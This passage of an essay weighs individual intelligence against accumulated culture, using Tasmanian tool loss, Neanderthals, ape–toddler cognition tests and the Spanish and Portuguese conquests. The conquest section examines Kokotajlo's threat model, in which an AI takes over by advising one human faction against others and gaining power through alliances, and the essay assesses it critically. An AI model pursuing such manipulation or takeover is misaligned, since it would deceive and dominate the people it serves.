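International tests of mathematics and science avoid some of these problems. They give pupils in many countries similar questions at about the same time, and nobody has to treat the results as a measure of general intelligence. In a study published in 2000, the economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko used such tests from 31 countries and extended the sample to 80 by estimating scores for others. The economies of countries with higher scores grew faster, even when Hanushek and Kimko left out East Asia. Scores predicted growth better than years of schooling did, which makes sense if children learn little from a year in a school without textbooks.

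Hanushek and Kimko also found Jones's contrast. Immigrants to the United States from high-scoring countries earned more than those from low-scoring ones, but the gap was much smaller than the growth results would suggest. They write that simple comparisons of countries "appear to overstate the causal impact" of test scores. Jones thinks the larger effect across countries may be real and due to spillovers, which would also fit the data.

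Comparing places that have more in common than countries do can help narrow the possible explanations. *Knowledge Capital and Aggregate Income Differences* (Hanushek, Ruhose and Woessmann, 2015) examines US states, which share a currency and a federal government. But people move easily between states, so skilled workers may move to rich states as well as make states rich.

Economists who use other methods disagree about how much skills of any kind contribute to income gaps between countries. Hendricks and Schoellman, in *Skilled labor productivity and cross-country income differences*, attribute between half and three-quarters of these gaps to human capital, which means people's skills, education and health. Caselli and Ciccone, in *The Human Capital Stock*, show that the answer depends on why skilled workers earn more than unskilled ones. If the reason is mainly a country's technology and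 institutions, human capital explains none of the gaps.

### The contrast without national IQ

Without the national IQ data, the claim that an IQ point is worth six times as much to a nation as to a person would have to be dropped. The evidence about individuals would remain, because it comes from people who took tests themselves. So would the experiments on cooperation and the arithmetic of the O-ring model, since neither relies on national averages. School tests would also still show that higher-scoring countries grow faster, by more than individual wages would suggest.

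The wages of immigrants support a simpler version of the contrast. Among immigrants to the United States from different Asian countries, average wages differ by only about 20 to 30 per cent, while incomes in those countries differ severalfold. Some of this is due to who migrates, but it still suggests that where people work affects their output much more than the skills they bring. We can't tell from wages alone whether this is because their new neighbours are cleverer, as Patel's argument requires, or because those neighbours have inherited better tools and institutions, as in Grace's story of Alice and Bob.

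Output per worker is also a better measure of a country's power to do things than of its power over other people. A rich country can afford more soldiers and better weapons, but many rich countries have never conquered anyone.

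## Apes, Tasmania and Neanderthals: brains against accumulated knowledge

It is also unclear whether humanity as a whole succeeded because its members are clever or because of the knowledge they inherited. Many arguments about AI risk start from the fact that humans control far more of the world than other apes do. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky attributes this to the human brain. His explanation suggests that a better mind could do to us what we did to other species. Grace's story of Alice and Bob suggests that a human brain without inherited knowledge achieves very little.

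Grace also points out that cleverer species do not generally control less clever ones. Elephants do not rule gnats, and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling their environment. This is weak evidence, because elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, but it leaves humans as almost the only example of a species that came to dominate through intelligence. Humans differ from chimpanzees in their brains and in how much knowledge they pass on, so this example alone is not enough to tell which difference mattered. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by testing children too young to have learned much, and by studying people who had ordinary human brains but few others to learn from.

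### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of great apes. If a larger brain simply makes an animal better at thinking, humans should beat apes at every kind of problem. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared this idea with the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people. On this view, these skills appear early in childhood, and children use them to acquire the rest, from language to arithmetic. If so, children at some age should understand objects no better than apes do but already understand people much better.

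The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. All did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger, or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social. In one, participants watched someone solve a problem and then tried it themselves, and in another they had to work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

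Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right, and orangutans about 59 per cent. In the social trials, children got about 74 per cent right and both kinds of ape got 33 to 36 per cent. The percentages mean little on their own, because participants could guess the answers to some tasks and not others, but the children's lead over the apes was much larger in the social trials.

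Although chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks overall, chimpanzees were better at following a reward when its location changed, adding quantities, and using the stick. Children were better at three tasks that required judging cause and effect before acting. They also led on five of the six social tasks.

These results support the cultural hypothesis, with some reservations. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and well into their development, while the children had barely started theirs. The study therefore shows that the social skills come early in human children, but it cannot rule out that adult humans have a general advantage. The children had also been talking for about a year, and they may have found the human experimenters' gestures easier to read than the apes did.

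Other species have done surprisingly well on the same tests. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a similar result for ravens. The great apes' larger brains may give them little advantage on such problems, or the tasks may be too coarse to reveal one. In that case, the tests may also have missed a difference between toddlers and chimpanzees.

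### Henrich's model of cumulative culture

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich examines in detail what human social learning makes possible. His main claim, according to Clarke and Heyes's broadly sympathetic review, *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (2016), is that humans can live in so many habitats, and dominate most of the animals in them, because of technology and institutions that build up over generations, not because individuals are innately smart.

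*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) describes the bone-tipped arrow of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and small errors made the arrow much worse. It is hard to imagine one person inventing all of this, but in Henrich's account such designs can develop over generations because people copy whoever seems most skilful. Most copies are slightly worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies those.

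Henrich turned this account into a mathematical model. Suppose *N* people have some skill, such as making fishing nets, and in each generation every learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Copying is biased, so the most common result falls short of the expert's skill by an amount *a*. It is also noisy, because learners misremember, guess and experiment in different ways, and *b* measures the spread of their results.

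Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. The mean of this curve lies 0.577*b* above its most common value. When the skills of *N* people follow the curve, the best of them is expected to be *b* ln *N* above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Copying the best person instead of an average one therefore raises skill by *b* ln *N*, while errors in copying change it by −*a* + 0.577*b*. Adding the two gives

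change in average skill per generation = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill improves only if this is positive, which means that the number of learners must exceed

*N*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577).

The ratio *a*/*b* represents how hard a skill is to pass on. If it is 7, the threshold is about 616 people. The table shows what happens to easier and harder skills when the number of learners drops from 4,000 to 1,000, which is Henrich's example. Changes are in units of *b* per generation.

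| Difficulty of the skill (*a*/*b*) | Learners needed | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.87 | +2.48 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

Losing three-quarters of the learners only slows improvement in the easier skills, but a skill with a ratio of 8 goes from slow improvement to decline. Individuals may still occasionally rediscover better techniques during the decline, but too few people copy them well enough to preserve them.

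All learners in the model are equally clever, since they draw from the same distribution. The best net-maker among 4,000 people is better than the best among 1,000 only because more people have tried. Variety also helps, because if learners all made the same mistakes, *b* would be small and a population would need to be much larger to make any progress.

### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and flooded the land bridge, and the Tasmanians were isolated until Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century. By then they had only about 24 kinds of tools and equipment. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these plus hundreds of others, including boomerangs, barbed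 spears, nets and sewn bark canoes.

The archaeological record suggests that the Tasmanians had lost some of their technology. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Henrich thinks people had probably used some of them to make warm clothing, which the Tasmanians also lacked when Europeans met them. But their stone tools gradually became finer over the same period. This is consistent with the model, in which a smaller population can keep improving skills that are easy to learn while losing harder ones.

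About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. If we leave out children and assume that men and women learned different crafts, each craft had about 1,000 learners, or about 800 without older people, who rarely take up new techniques. A skill with a ratio of 7 would still improve, and only skills with a ratio above about 7.3 (for 800 learners) or 7.5 (for 1,000) would decline. Nobody knows the ratio for bone tools or fishing nets, though Henrich hopes that experimental archaeologists will measure it. Until they do, anyone can explain a lost skill by assuming its ratio was above 7.5.

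Some archaeologists argue that the Tasmanians gave up these things because they were better off without them. Grease and ochre on the skin, for example, might have kept out the cold better than clothing did. Henrich answers by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further south in a similar climate. The Fuegians hunted seals too, but with nets, harpoons, and bows and arrows, and they wore sewn capes and leggings over greased skin. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north. Henrich also mentions the Tiwi, about 5,500 islanders off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest food-getting tools.

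Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They write that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining ochre, and performing a rich repertoire of songs and dances, all of which were probably harder to learn. Vaesen and colleagues also list seaworthy bark canoes among the Tasmanians' more difficult products, while Henrich describes the same boats as crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull.

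The loss of fishing is also disputed. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and the islanders whom Europeans met were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. But one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that if the Tasmanians never fished, that is just as puzzling as if they had stopped, since people on other cool coasts fished. This is reasonable, but it changes the claim, because a skill that people never had is evidence of slow progress rather than loss.

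Henrich, Boyd and colleagues responded to the critique later in 2016, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and argued that little in the theory depends on this one example. That may be true, but Tasmania is the theory's best-known example of a society losing knowledge, and the evidence is too uncertain to strongly support either side.

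### Islands, experiments and copying from parents

Pacific islands offer a cleaner test than a single case, because the sea limits how much people learn from their neighbours. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten societies, using descriptions of their fishing gear from around the time of early European contact. The number of tool types ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii. They found that islands with small populations had less complicated equipment. Two earlier studies had found no such pattern, but they covered continental peoples and lacked data on how much contact those peoples had with others.

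Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar relationship in 40 farming and herding groups. Collard also co-wrote the critique, which lists eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation. Only the Oceanian study and his own study of farmers and herders supported the population theory. Four of the others found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, presumably because people make more elaborate tools where failing to get food is more dangerous. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, also disputes the Oceanian result.

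Even a correlation between population and tools would not show that larger societies have better tools because they have more people to copy from. Better nets and canoes feed more people, so an island could have a large population because it has good technology. Vaesen and colleagues add that larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time canoe-builder gets more practice than someone who also has to fish. Specialization could therefore explain why larger societies have better tools.

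Experiments can rule out reverse causation, because researchers choose the size of the groups. Maxime Derex and colleagues did this in 2013 with a computer game in which groups of two to 16 players made virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, which were harder to make than the arrowheads, and copied one another between attempts. Larger groups were better at preserving both skills and improved them more often. Henrich and colleagues cite this as evidence for the "Tasmanian effect" and complain that the critique ignores the experiments. The game shows that group size can matter when people try to copy the most successful player, but it doesn't show whether people in small societies learned that way for thousands of years.

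Vaesen and colleagues say that small populations did not cause the loss of skills. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. Computer simulations show no link between population size and skill if everyone learns this way, or if everyone copies the most common behaviour. People can also make up for a shortage of experts by practising more.

Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. If a proportion *p* of learners copy the expert and the rest copy their parents, his equation becomes

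change in average skill = *p*[−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)].

Progress is slower, but the threshold stays the same as long as some learners copy the expert. This version assumes that people lose no skill on average when they learn from their parents, which seems generous. But even if parents' skills were just as hard to copy, the threshold would at most double when half the learners copied the expert, because a population twice as large would have as many people copying the expert as before. Henrich and colleagues also cite studies in which people first learn from their parents and later switch to someone more successful. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, learn from great hunters and respected shamans in this way. So the assumption that people copy only the best is unrealistic, but the model works without it.

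The two sides also disagree about how to count people. Henrich and colleagues argue that *N* is the number of people who share information, which a census of one tribe may greatly underestimate. This could explain why the theory does better on islands than on continents. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can blame any failed prediction on counting the wrong people. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, a later theoretical paper, finds that the right count depends on who learns from whom and on the structure of their social network. Some results also depend on what counts as a complex tool. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, show that population size matters much less in such models if complexity means how much a tool's parts depend on one another.

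Contact between groups may also matter because it lets them combine their inventions. In the model of *Greater than the sum of its parts*, populations first develop separately, then combine their inventions to produce innovations that neither had. Small differences in population size then have disproportionately large effects. In Henrich's model, by contrast, doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69*b* to the change in each generation.

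This dispute is about how much population size affects the growth of knowledge, and the evidence for a strong effect is mixed. Both sides accept that knowledge accumulates. Grace's explanation of human success requires only that people inherit far more knowledge than they could invent, and that is true even if toolkit size depends mostly on climate or specialisation.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had arrived from Africa. Brain size alone cannot explain which group survived, so researchers have proposed several other differences.

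Brains of the same size may still work differently. Neanderthal skulls were longer and lower than ours, which suggests that parts of the brain had different proportions, but we can't test Neanderthals' intelligence directly. Their plainer tools and rarer ornaments are unreliable evidence of lesser ability, though people have often relied on them. Tasmanians had the same brains as their neighbours but far simpler equipment, whatever the reason. Recent archaeology also makes a large gap in planning ability less plausible. Kindler and colleagues reported in 2025 that Neanderthals at Neumark-Nord in Germany had broken up the bones of at least 172 large animals beside a lake about 125,000 years ago, apparently to extract the fat by heating them in water.

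Henrich speculates that the technological differences came from the size and sociability of Neanderthal groups, not from genes for greater cognitive ability. In 2016, Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki explored a related idea using the Lotka–Volterra equations for two species competing for the same resources, in which growth in either population holds back the other. They added a feedback between each species' level of culture and its population size. In this model, a small group of modern humans could drive out a larger population of Neanderthals if modern humans were better at learning, but also if the two species were cognitively equal and modern humans arrived with more culture. We therefore cannot infer from the Neanderthals' disappearance which of these was true.

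The archaeological evidence for a link with population is also weak here. An influential 2009 model attributed the spread of more complex tools and art to growing populations. Vaesen and colleagues point to later genetic estimates suggesting that in Europe this change happened when the population was at a historic low.

Modern humans may have replaced Neanderthals without having any advantage over them. In a 2017 model by Kolodny and Feldman, small bands of both species die out at random and other bands take over their territory. Neither species is better at surviving or expanding, but modern humans keep arriving from Africa while no new Neanderthals arrive, so chance eventually eliminates the Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman offer this as a null hypothesis, a simple explanation that more elaborate ones must improve on. Modern humans may still have had an advantage, but the model shows that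 their success is not enough to prove it.

Neanderthals may also have been at risk of extinction before modern humans arrived. The genome of a Neanderthal woman from the Altai Mountains in Siberia shows that her parents were as closely related as half-siblings. Vaesen and three other colleagues calculated in 2019 that inbreeding, the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population, and random swings in births and deaths might have been enough to cause extinction without any competition. Population size would again be important, but for biological rather than cultural reasons.

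The Neanderthals did not disappear completely, because people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 1 to 2 per cent of their DNA from them. The two groups had children together, and some Neanderthals may have been absorbed into larger populations. In a mathematical model published in 2025, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini found that repeated small migrations of modern humans could have diluted the Neanderthals' genes almost completely within 10,000 to 30,000 years. Like the chance explanation, this explanation does not require any difference in ability between the two groups.

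These explanations are compatible, and a small, scattered population would have made most of them more likely. The case counts against the idea that the larger-brained or cleverer group must have won, but it is poor evidence that culture decided the outcome. Researchers know much less about either side's abilities, numbers or knowledge than about the result.

### The abilities that culture depends on

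Individual brains also matter. Chimpanzees and orangutans learn from one another, and Henrich cites research showing that their groups have larger cultural repertoires when individuals spend more time with others beyond their close kin. But no group of apes has developed anything like the Fuegian arrow. Henrich describes cumulative culture as "the joint product" of evolved cognitive abilities and social conditions.

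In his equation, the values of *a* and *b* depend partly on the skill and partly on the learners' minds. A skill with an *a*/*b* ratio of 7 needs about 616 people. If a species copied so badly that the ratio was 14, it would need about 675,000 people, all learning from the same expert. Reducing *a* by one unit of *b* has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7. In this model, a modest improvement in individual learning ability can therefore substitute for a great many additional people, and a species below a certain level of ability could never gather enough members to compensate.

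This fits with where the toddlers did best. They were already far ahead of the apes at social learning, communication and understanding intentions, the abilities they would need to absorb what adults know. Herrmann and colleagues describe these skills as a "bootstrap" for the rest of human thought, and expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. In their view, the brain is essential for learning from others, rather than for outthinking competitors.

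The ability to learn from others also differs somewhat from the intelligence that tests measure. Someone can be excellent at abstract puzzles but poor at picking a good teacher or reading an instructor's intentions. A cleverer newcomer therefore might not participate in a culture any better, and someone who excels at copying others might not invent much.

Yudkowsky is right that no number of chimpanzees could have built a steam engine, because they lack the brains for it. Grace is also right that humans built one only after many generations had contributed. Human brains gave our species an advantage over others partly by making it possible to accumulate knowledge. In contests between human societies, both sides can already do this, so differences in what they inherited, how many people they could learn from and what they could borrow from others can matter much more.

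## Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean: small European forces in the sixteenth century

Between 1506 and 1533, small expeditions from Portugal and Spain defeated much larger powers in Asia and the Americas. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that these conquests make it more plausible that a small AI could take over the world.

### Kokotajlo's argument

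Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each usually had about a thousand European soldiers or fewer, and fought states with far more people and wealth than he had. They had to learn much of the local politics as they went. Cortés also had to defeat an army that the Spanish governor of Cuba sent to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards in the middle of his conquest.

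Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of the Europeans' success. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but men in armour could still die, and gunpowder ran short. Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo uses a thought experiment to try to separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of the people who used it. Suppose Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly, and left. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did.

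Kokotajlo guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors knew whom to ally with and when they could get away with breaking a promise, while their opponents often misjudged them. He attributes this skill to experience rather than natural talent, because it would be odd for one small region to produce so many exceptional commanders at once. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century taking ports and building forts along the coast of Africa.

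Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its enemies'. An AI might therefore not need god-like technology to take over. It could advise one human faction against the others and end up as the real ruler. Kokotajlo writes "I am not a historian" and says he had not investigated the cases in detail.

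In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo added that military takeover is a "diplomatic process" of convincing people to obey. A conqueror does this partly by beating rivals in battle and partly by becoming the claimant people expect everyone else to follow. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than everyone at once. Most of the power gained this way is granted power. Kokotajlo had read some history books by then, and they had not changed his overall opinion.

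### Mexico

Cortés reached the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 450 men, according to Hassig's *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (2016). He left a third of them at a new settlement, Vera Cruz, and took several coastal chiefs hostage to stop anyone from killing the men he left there or cutting off their food. In August he marched inland with about 300 Spaniards, 200 local porters and 40 or 50 local warriors.

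In September they came to Tlaxcala, an independent state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs attacked with a much larger army, but only their front ranks could reach the enemy, and Spanish crossbows, light cannon and harquebuses (early muskets) broke up their formations. The Spaniards were too few to take advantage of this. After about three weeks they had lost more than 45 men and nearly run out of food, and a longer fight would have destroyed them.

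Instead the Spaniards and Tlaxcaltecs made an alliance. Cortés claimed it as his victory, but Hassig is sure that the Tlaxcaltecs proposed it. They were losing their war with the Aztecs, who had similar weapons and tactics, and neither side could easily break the other's lines. The Spaniards could open gaps for Tlaxcala's army to attack through. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, stresses a different motive. Cortés wrote that he had burned more than ten Tlaxcaltec villages, and that the Tlaxcaltecs made peace to save the rest. Both motives could have mattered, though Cortés was writing to his king and had good reason to present himself as the victor.

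The Spaniards entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, on 8 November. It was an island city of more than 200,000 people, reached by causeways across a lake. In Hassig's account, Cortés took the Aztec ruler Moctezuma hostage six days later and ruled through him for about eight months. Townsend doubts this, because a few hundred men who relied on their hosts for every meal could not have arrested a king without causing chaos, and Cortés made no effort to tell anyone else about it at the time. She dates the arrest to April 1520. Cortés also had a legal reason to claim that Moctezuma had submitted early, since the Spanish king could annex a territory only if its people joined him voluntarily or he won it in a just war. If Townsend is right, Cortés spent most of that winter as a guest, and his account of ruling through Moctezuma was partly invented.

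In April 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed with the governor's army. Cortés took 266 men to the coast, defeated Narváez mainly through bribery and treachery, and added the survivors to his own force. While he was away, the officer he had left in charge of Tenochtitlan massacred unarmed Aztecs at a religious festival, and the city revolted. Cortés returned in June with about 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 Tlaxcaltecs, but the Aztecs trapped them in their quarters until they had almost no food. Cortés and his forces fled on the night of 30 June, leaving behind the body of Moctezuma, who had been murdered. Hassig estimates that more than 860 Spaniards died and fewer than 500 escaped, without any of their cannon. Townsend estimates that 400 to 600 Spaniards died, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcaltecs.

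Tlaxcala could have killed the survivors but took them in. The alliance was already ten months old, and Tlaxcala had never belonged to the empire, though Kokotajlo's summary has Cortés forming the alliance at this point with a city that was thinking about rebelling. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies, and that none mattered more than the Tlaxcaltecs. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a safe refuge, and knowledge of the land and of how the Aztecs fought.

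In October smallpox, which had come with Narváez's expedition, reached the Valley of Mexico. It killed about 40 per cent of the people of central Mexico within a year, including Moctezuma's successor. The allies marched back at the end of December, and Tetzcoco, the empire's second city, let them in because a claimant to its throne was with them. From there they spent months cutting the capital off from outside help, though they lost several battles. Cortés also had 13 small sailing ships built to control the lake. The American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* describes his plan to make them in pieces in Tlaxcala, carry the pieces overland and assemble them near the capital. The assault began on 22 May 1521, and the last Aztec ruler, Cuauhtemoc, surrendered on 13 August.

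Kokotajlo puts the final army at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, which makes the Spanish share about 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. Hassig describes three land armies, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 allies, which gives 0.8 to 1.0 per cent. Cortés counted about 900 men in April, including those who would sail the ships. Even if all of them had fought alongside 60,000 allies, the lowest total from Hassig's figures, they would have made up only 1.5 per cent of the army.

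The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the idea that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec Empire, and Carballo agrees. It would be about as accurate to say that a Mexican coalition overthrew the Aztecs with the help of foreign specialists, but that description makes it hard to explain why the specialists ended up in charge. Kokotajlo also asks why they did, and why no local ruler used the Spaniards' quarrels to prevail.

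Part of Carballo's answer is that the allies expected a different kind of empire. Powerful cities in Mexico usually taxed their subjects and let them run their own affairs, while Spain wanted direct control. The Tlaxcaltecs spent the rest of the century defending a limited autonomy as an "Indian Republic". Townsend's answer is that more ships kept arriving. Seven reached the coast with men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more came early in 1521. She thinks Cortés kept his allies largely because they understood that more Spaniards would keep coming. Kokotajlo is right that the Spanish state never sent its full strength, but wrong that Cortés was cut off from resupply.

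### Peru

When Pizarro arrived, about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled an empire of 8 to 10 million people, according to *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025). Many of their subjects came from conquered peoples and obeyed mainly out of fear of the Inca army.

The Inca emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s while on campaign in what is now Ecuador, possibly of a European disease that had spread ahead of the Europeans. Sheppard's *The Inca Civil War* describes how the throne passed to his son Huascar in the capital, Cuzco, while another son, Atahualpa, stayed in the north. The brothers went to war, and Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro marched inland in 1532.

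Pizarro had 260 men by then, 62 on horseback, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*. He left some on the coast and took 168 to the town of Cajamarca, where Atahualpa was camped with a large army. On 16 November Atahualpa came to meet them in the town square with thousands of attendants, few of whom carried weapons. The Spaniards, hidden in the buildings around the square, opened fire, charged on horseback, killed his guards and took him prisoner.

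Atahualpa's army did not attack, probably because it feared for his life. He kept issuing orders from captivity, including one to kill Huascar, and had his subjects collect a huge ransom in gold and silver. The Spaniards kept the ransom and executed him in 1533. By then reinforcements had arrived. Pizarro marched on Cuzco with help from Huascar's supporters and from peoples such as the Huanca, who wanted to be rid of the Incas. He installed a young prince, Manco Inca, as a puppet ruler.

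Manco rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, attacked Lima and besieged Cuzco for months, but they could not retake the capital, and many of his followers eventually drifted away. He retreated into the mountains, where he and his successors held out until 1572. This 36-year guerrilla war is less famous than the first year of the conquest, according to a World History Encyclopedia interview with the writer Kim MacQuarrie.

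Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* attributes the outcome to superior technology, local alliances, disease and the civil war. Guns were probably the least important part of the technology. The military historian John Guilmartin gave much more weight to steel weapons and horses, which Europeans had used for many centuries. Pizarro also benefited from attacking a highly centralised empire that had just come out of a civil war, where one ambush gave him control of a ruler whom millions were used to obeying.

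### The Indian Ocean

Portuguese ships first reached India in 1498. A few years later the Portuguese crown adopted a plan to seize the ports that controlled the region's trade. Afonso took Goa in 1510, lost it within months to the sultan of Bijapur, and recaptured it the same year. Timoji, a local privateer who knew the coast and wanted the city's rulers gone for his own reasons, encouraged and aided the attack. In 1511 Afonso took Malacca, which commanded the route to China. Kokotajlo says he had completed the plan by 1513, but that year Afonso attacked Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515, the year he died.

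Unlike the Spanish in America, the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean had no epidemic to help them, and their enemies also had steel, horses and artillery. Their main advantage was ships sturdy enough to carry heavy guns. A fleet could bombard a port, land a thousand men and take them off again if the attack went badly. Once the Portuguese held a few harbours, they could also make merchants buy passes and seize the ships of those who refused.

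Any superiority the Portuguese had on land in western India was not enough for them to take and control large territories, according to *The First World Empire*, Resenha Crítica's review of a book on Portuguese warfare.

Jason Sharman, a scholar of international relations, uses such evidence to attack a popular explanation of European expansion. According to the "military revolution" thesis, constant war in Europe produced gunpowder weapons, new tactics and stronger states, which enabled Europeans to conquer other continents. Sharman objects in *Myths of military revolution* that European expeditions abroad lacked the features that defined this revolution in Europe. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states they could not have beaten. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military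 Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of his book, adds that Europeans in this period built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority.

Deference largely explains why the Portuguese kept their ports. The great Asian empires drew most of their wealth from farmland and had little reason to fight over a harbour, especially if the foreigners in it brought trade. Deference explains less about Malacca, where Afonso drove a sultan out of his capital. Sharman is also arguing mainly against a theory about what changed in European warfare after about 1500. Steel swords and cavalry are much older, so they could have given the Spaniards a large advantage over the Aztecs and Incas even if he is right.

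### Equipment, experience and commanders

Kokotajlo and Townsend disagree about how large that advantage was. Kokotajlo calls it modest, and says in his talk that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Townsend describes a huge gap. The Aztecs could shoot arrows six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire a gun, but the arrows rarely got through metal armour, while Spanish bolts and bullets went straight through cotton. Three horsemen could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Cortés recorded the first death among his men several weeks and many battles into the campaign that followed his escape from Tenochtitlan.

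Terrain explains much of the disagreement. The Spaniards were close to unbeatable on open ground, but they died in large numbers on causeways and in narrow gorges, where horses could not charge, as happened on the night they fled Tenochtitlan. The Portuguese lead over their enemies can fairly be called "modest", but the word is hard to apply to a war in which only one side had steel and cavalry. Still, a few hundred men could not have held down millions of people by force, even with a very large advantage.

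The Aztecs tried to offset the Spaniards' technological advantage. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire, and lured two of the Spanish ships into shallow water. They forced captured crossbowmen to shoot for them or teach them, but without success. When they captured a cannon, they had no powder or skilled gunners for it, so they sank it in the lake. However clever they were, two years was too little time to learn to make cannon and powder.

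The answer to the thought experiment about 500 local warriors depends on whose warriors they are. If they came from a small coastal town, they would probably have achieved little. But 500 Tlaxcaltecs with horses and steel would have had Tlaxcala's whole army behind them from the first day. On Hassig's account, Tlaxcala wanted the Spaniards because they could break Aztec lines, and its own men might have done that equally well. They could plausibly have beaten the Aztecs, but they would eventually have run out of powder and bolts, and nobody would have sent more. This need for resupply favours an explanation based on technology in Townsend's broad sense, which includes ships and navigation, and it does not require the Spaniards to have been more cunning.

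The evidence that the Spaniards were more cunning is mixed. In Townsend's account, Moctezuma was shrewd. He had watched the coast since 1517, sent painters to record the Spaniards' numbers and received constant reports as they approached. She argues that he let them into the city because he could not be sure of a quick victory, and a battle with heavy losses near the capital might have led his subjects to revolt. Some of the cunning may also have come from the Spaniards' allies. On the way to the capital, Cortés massacred the nobles of Cholula, a city that had once been allied to Tlaxcala. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcaltecs probably prompted the massacre to test his loyalty and get the city back.

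The Spaniards' experience is a better explanation. They knew that there were other continents, and had conquered people on islands nearer home. News could also reach them through their ports and printed books. Moctezuma could not have sent anyone to find the king of Spain. Pizarro couldn't read, but he lived among people who knew what Cortés had done. This kind of experience is part of cumulative culture.

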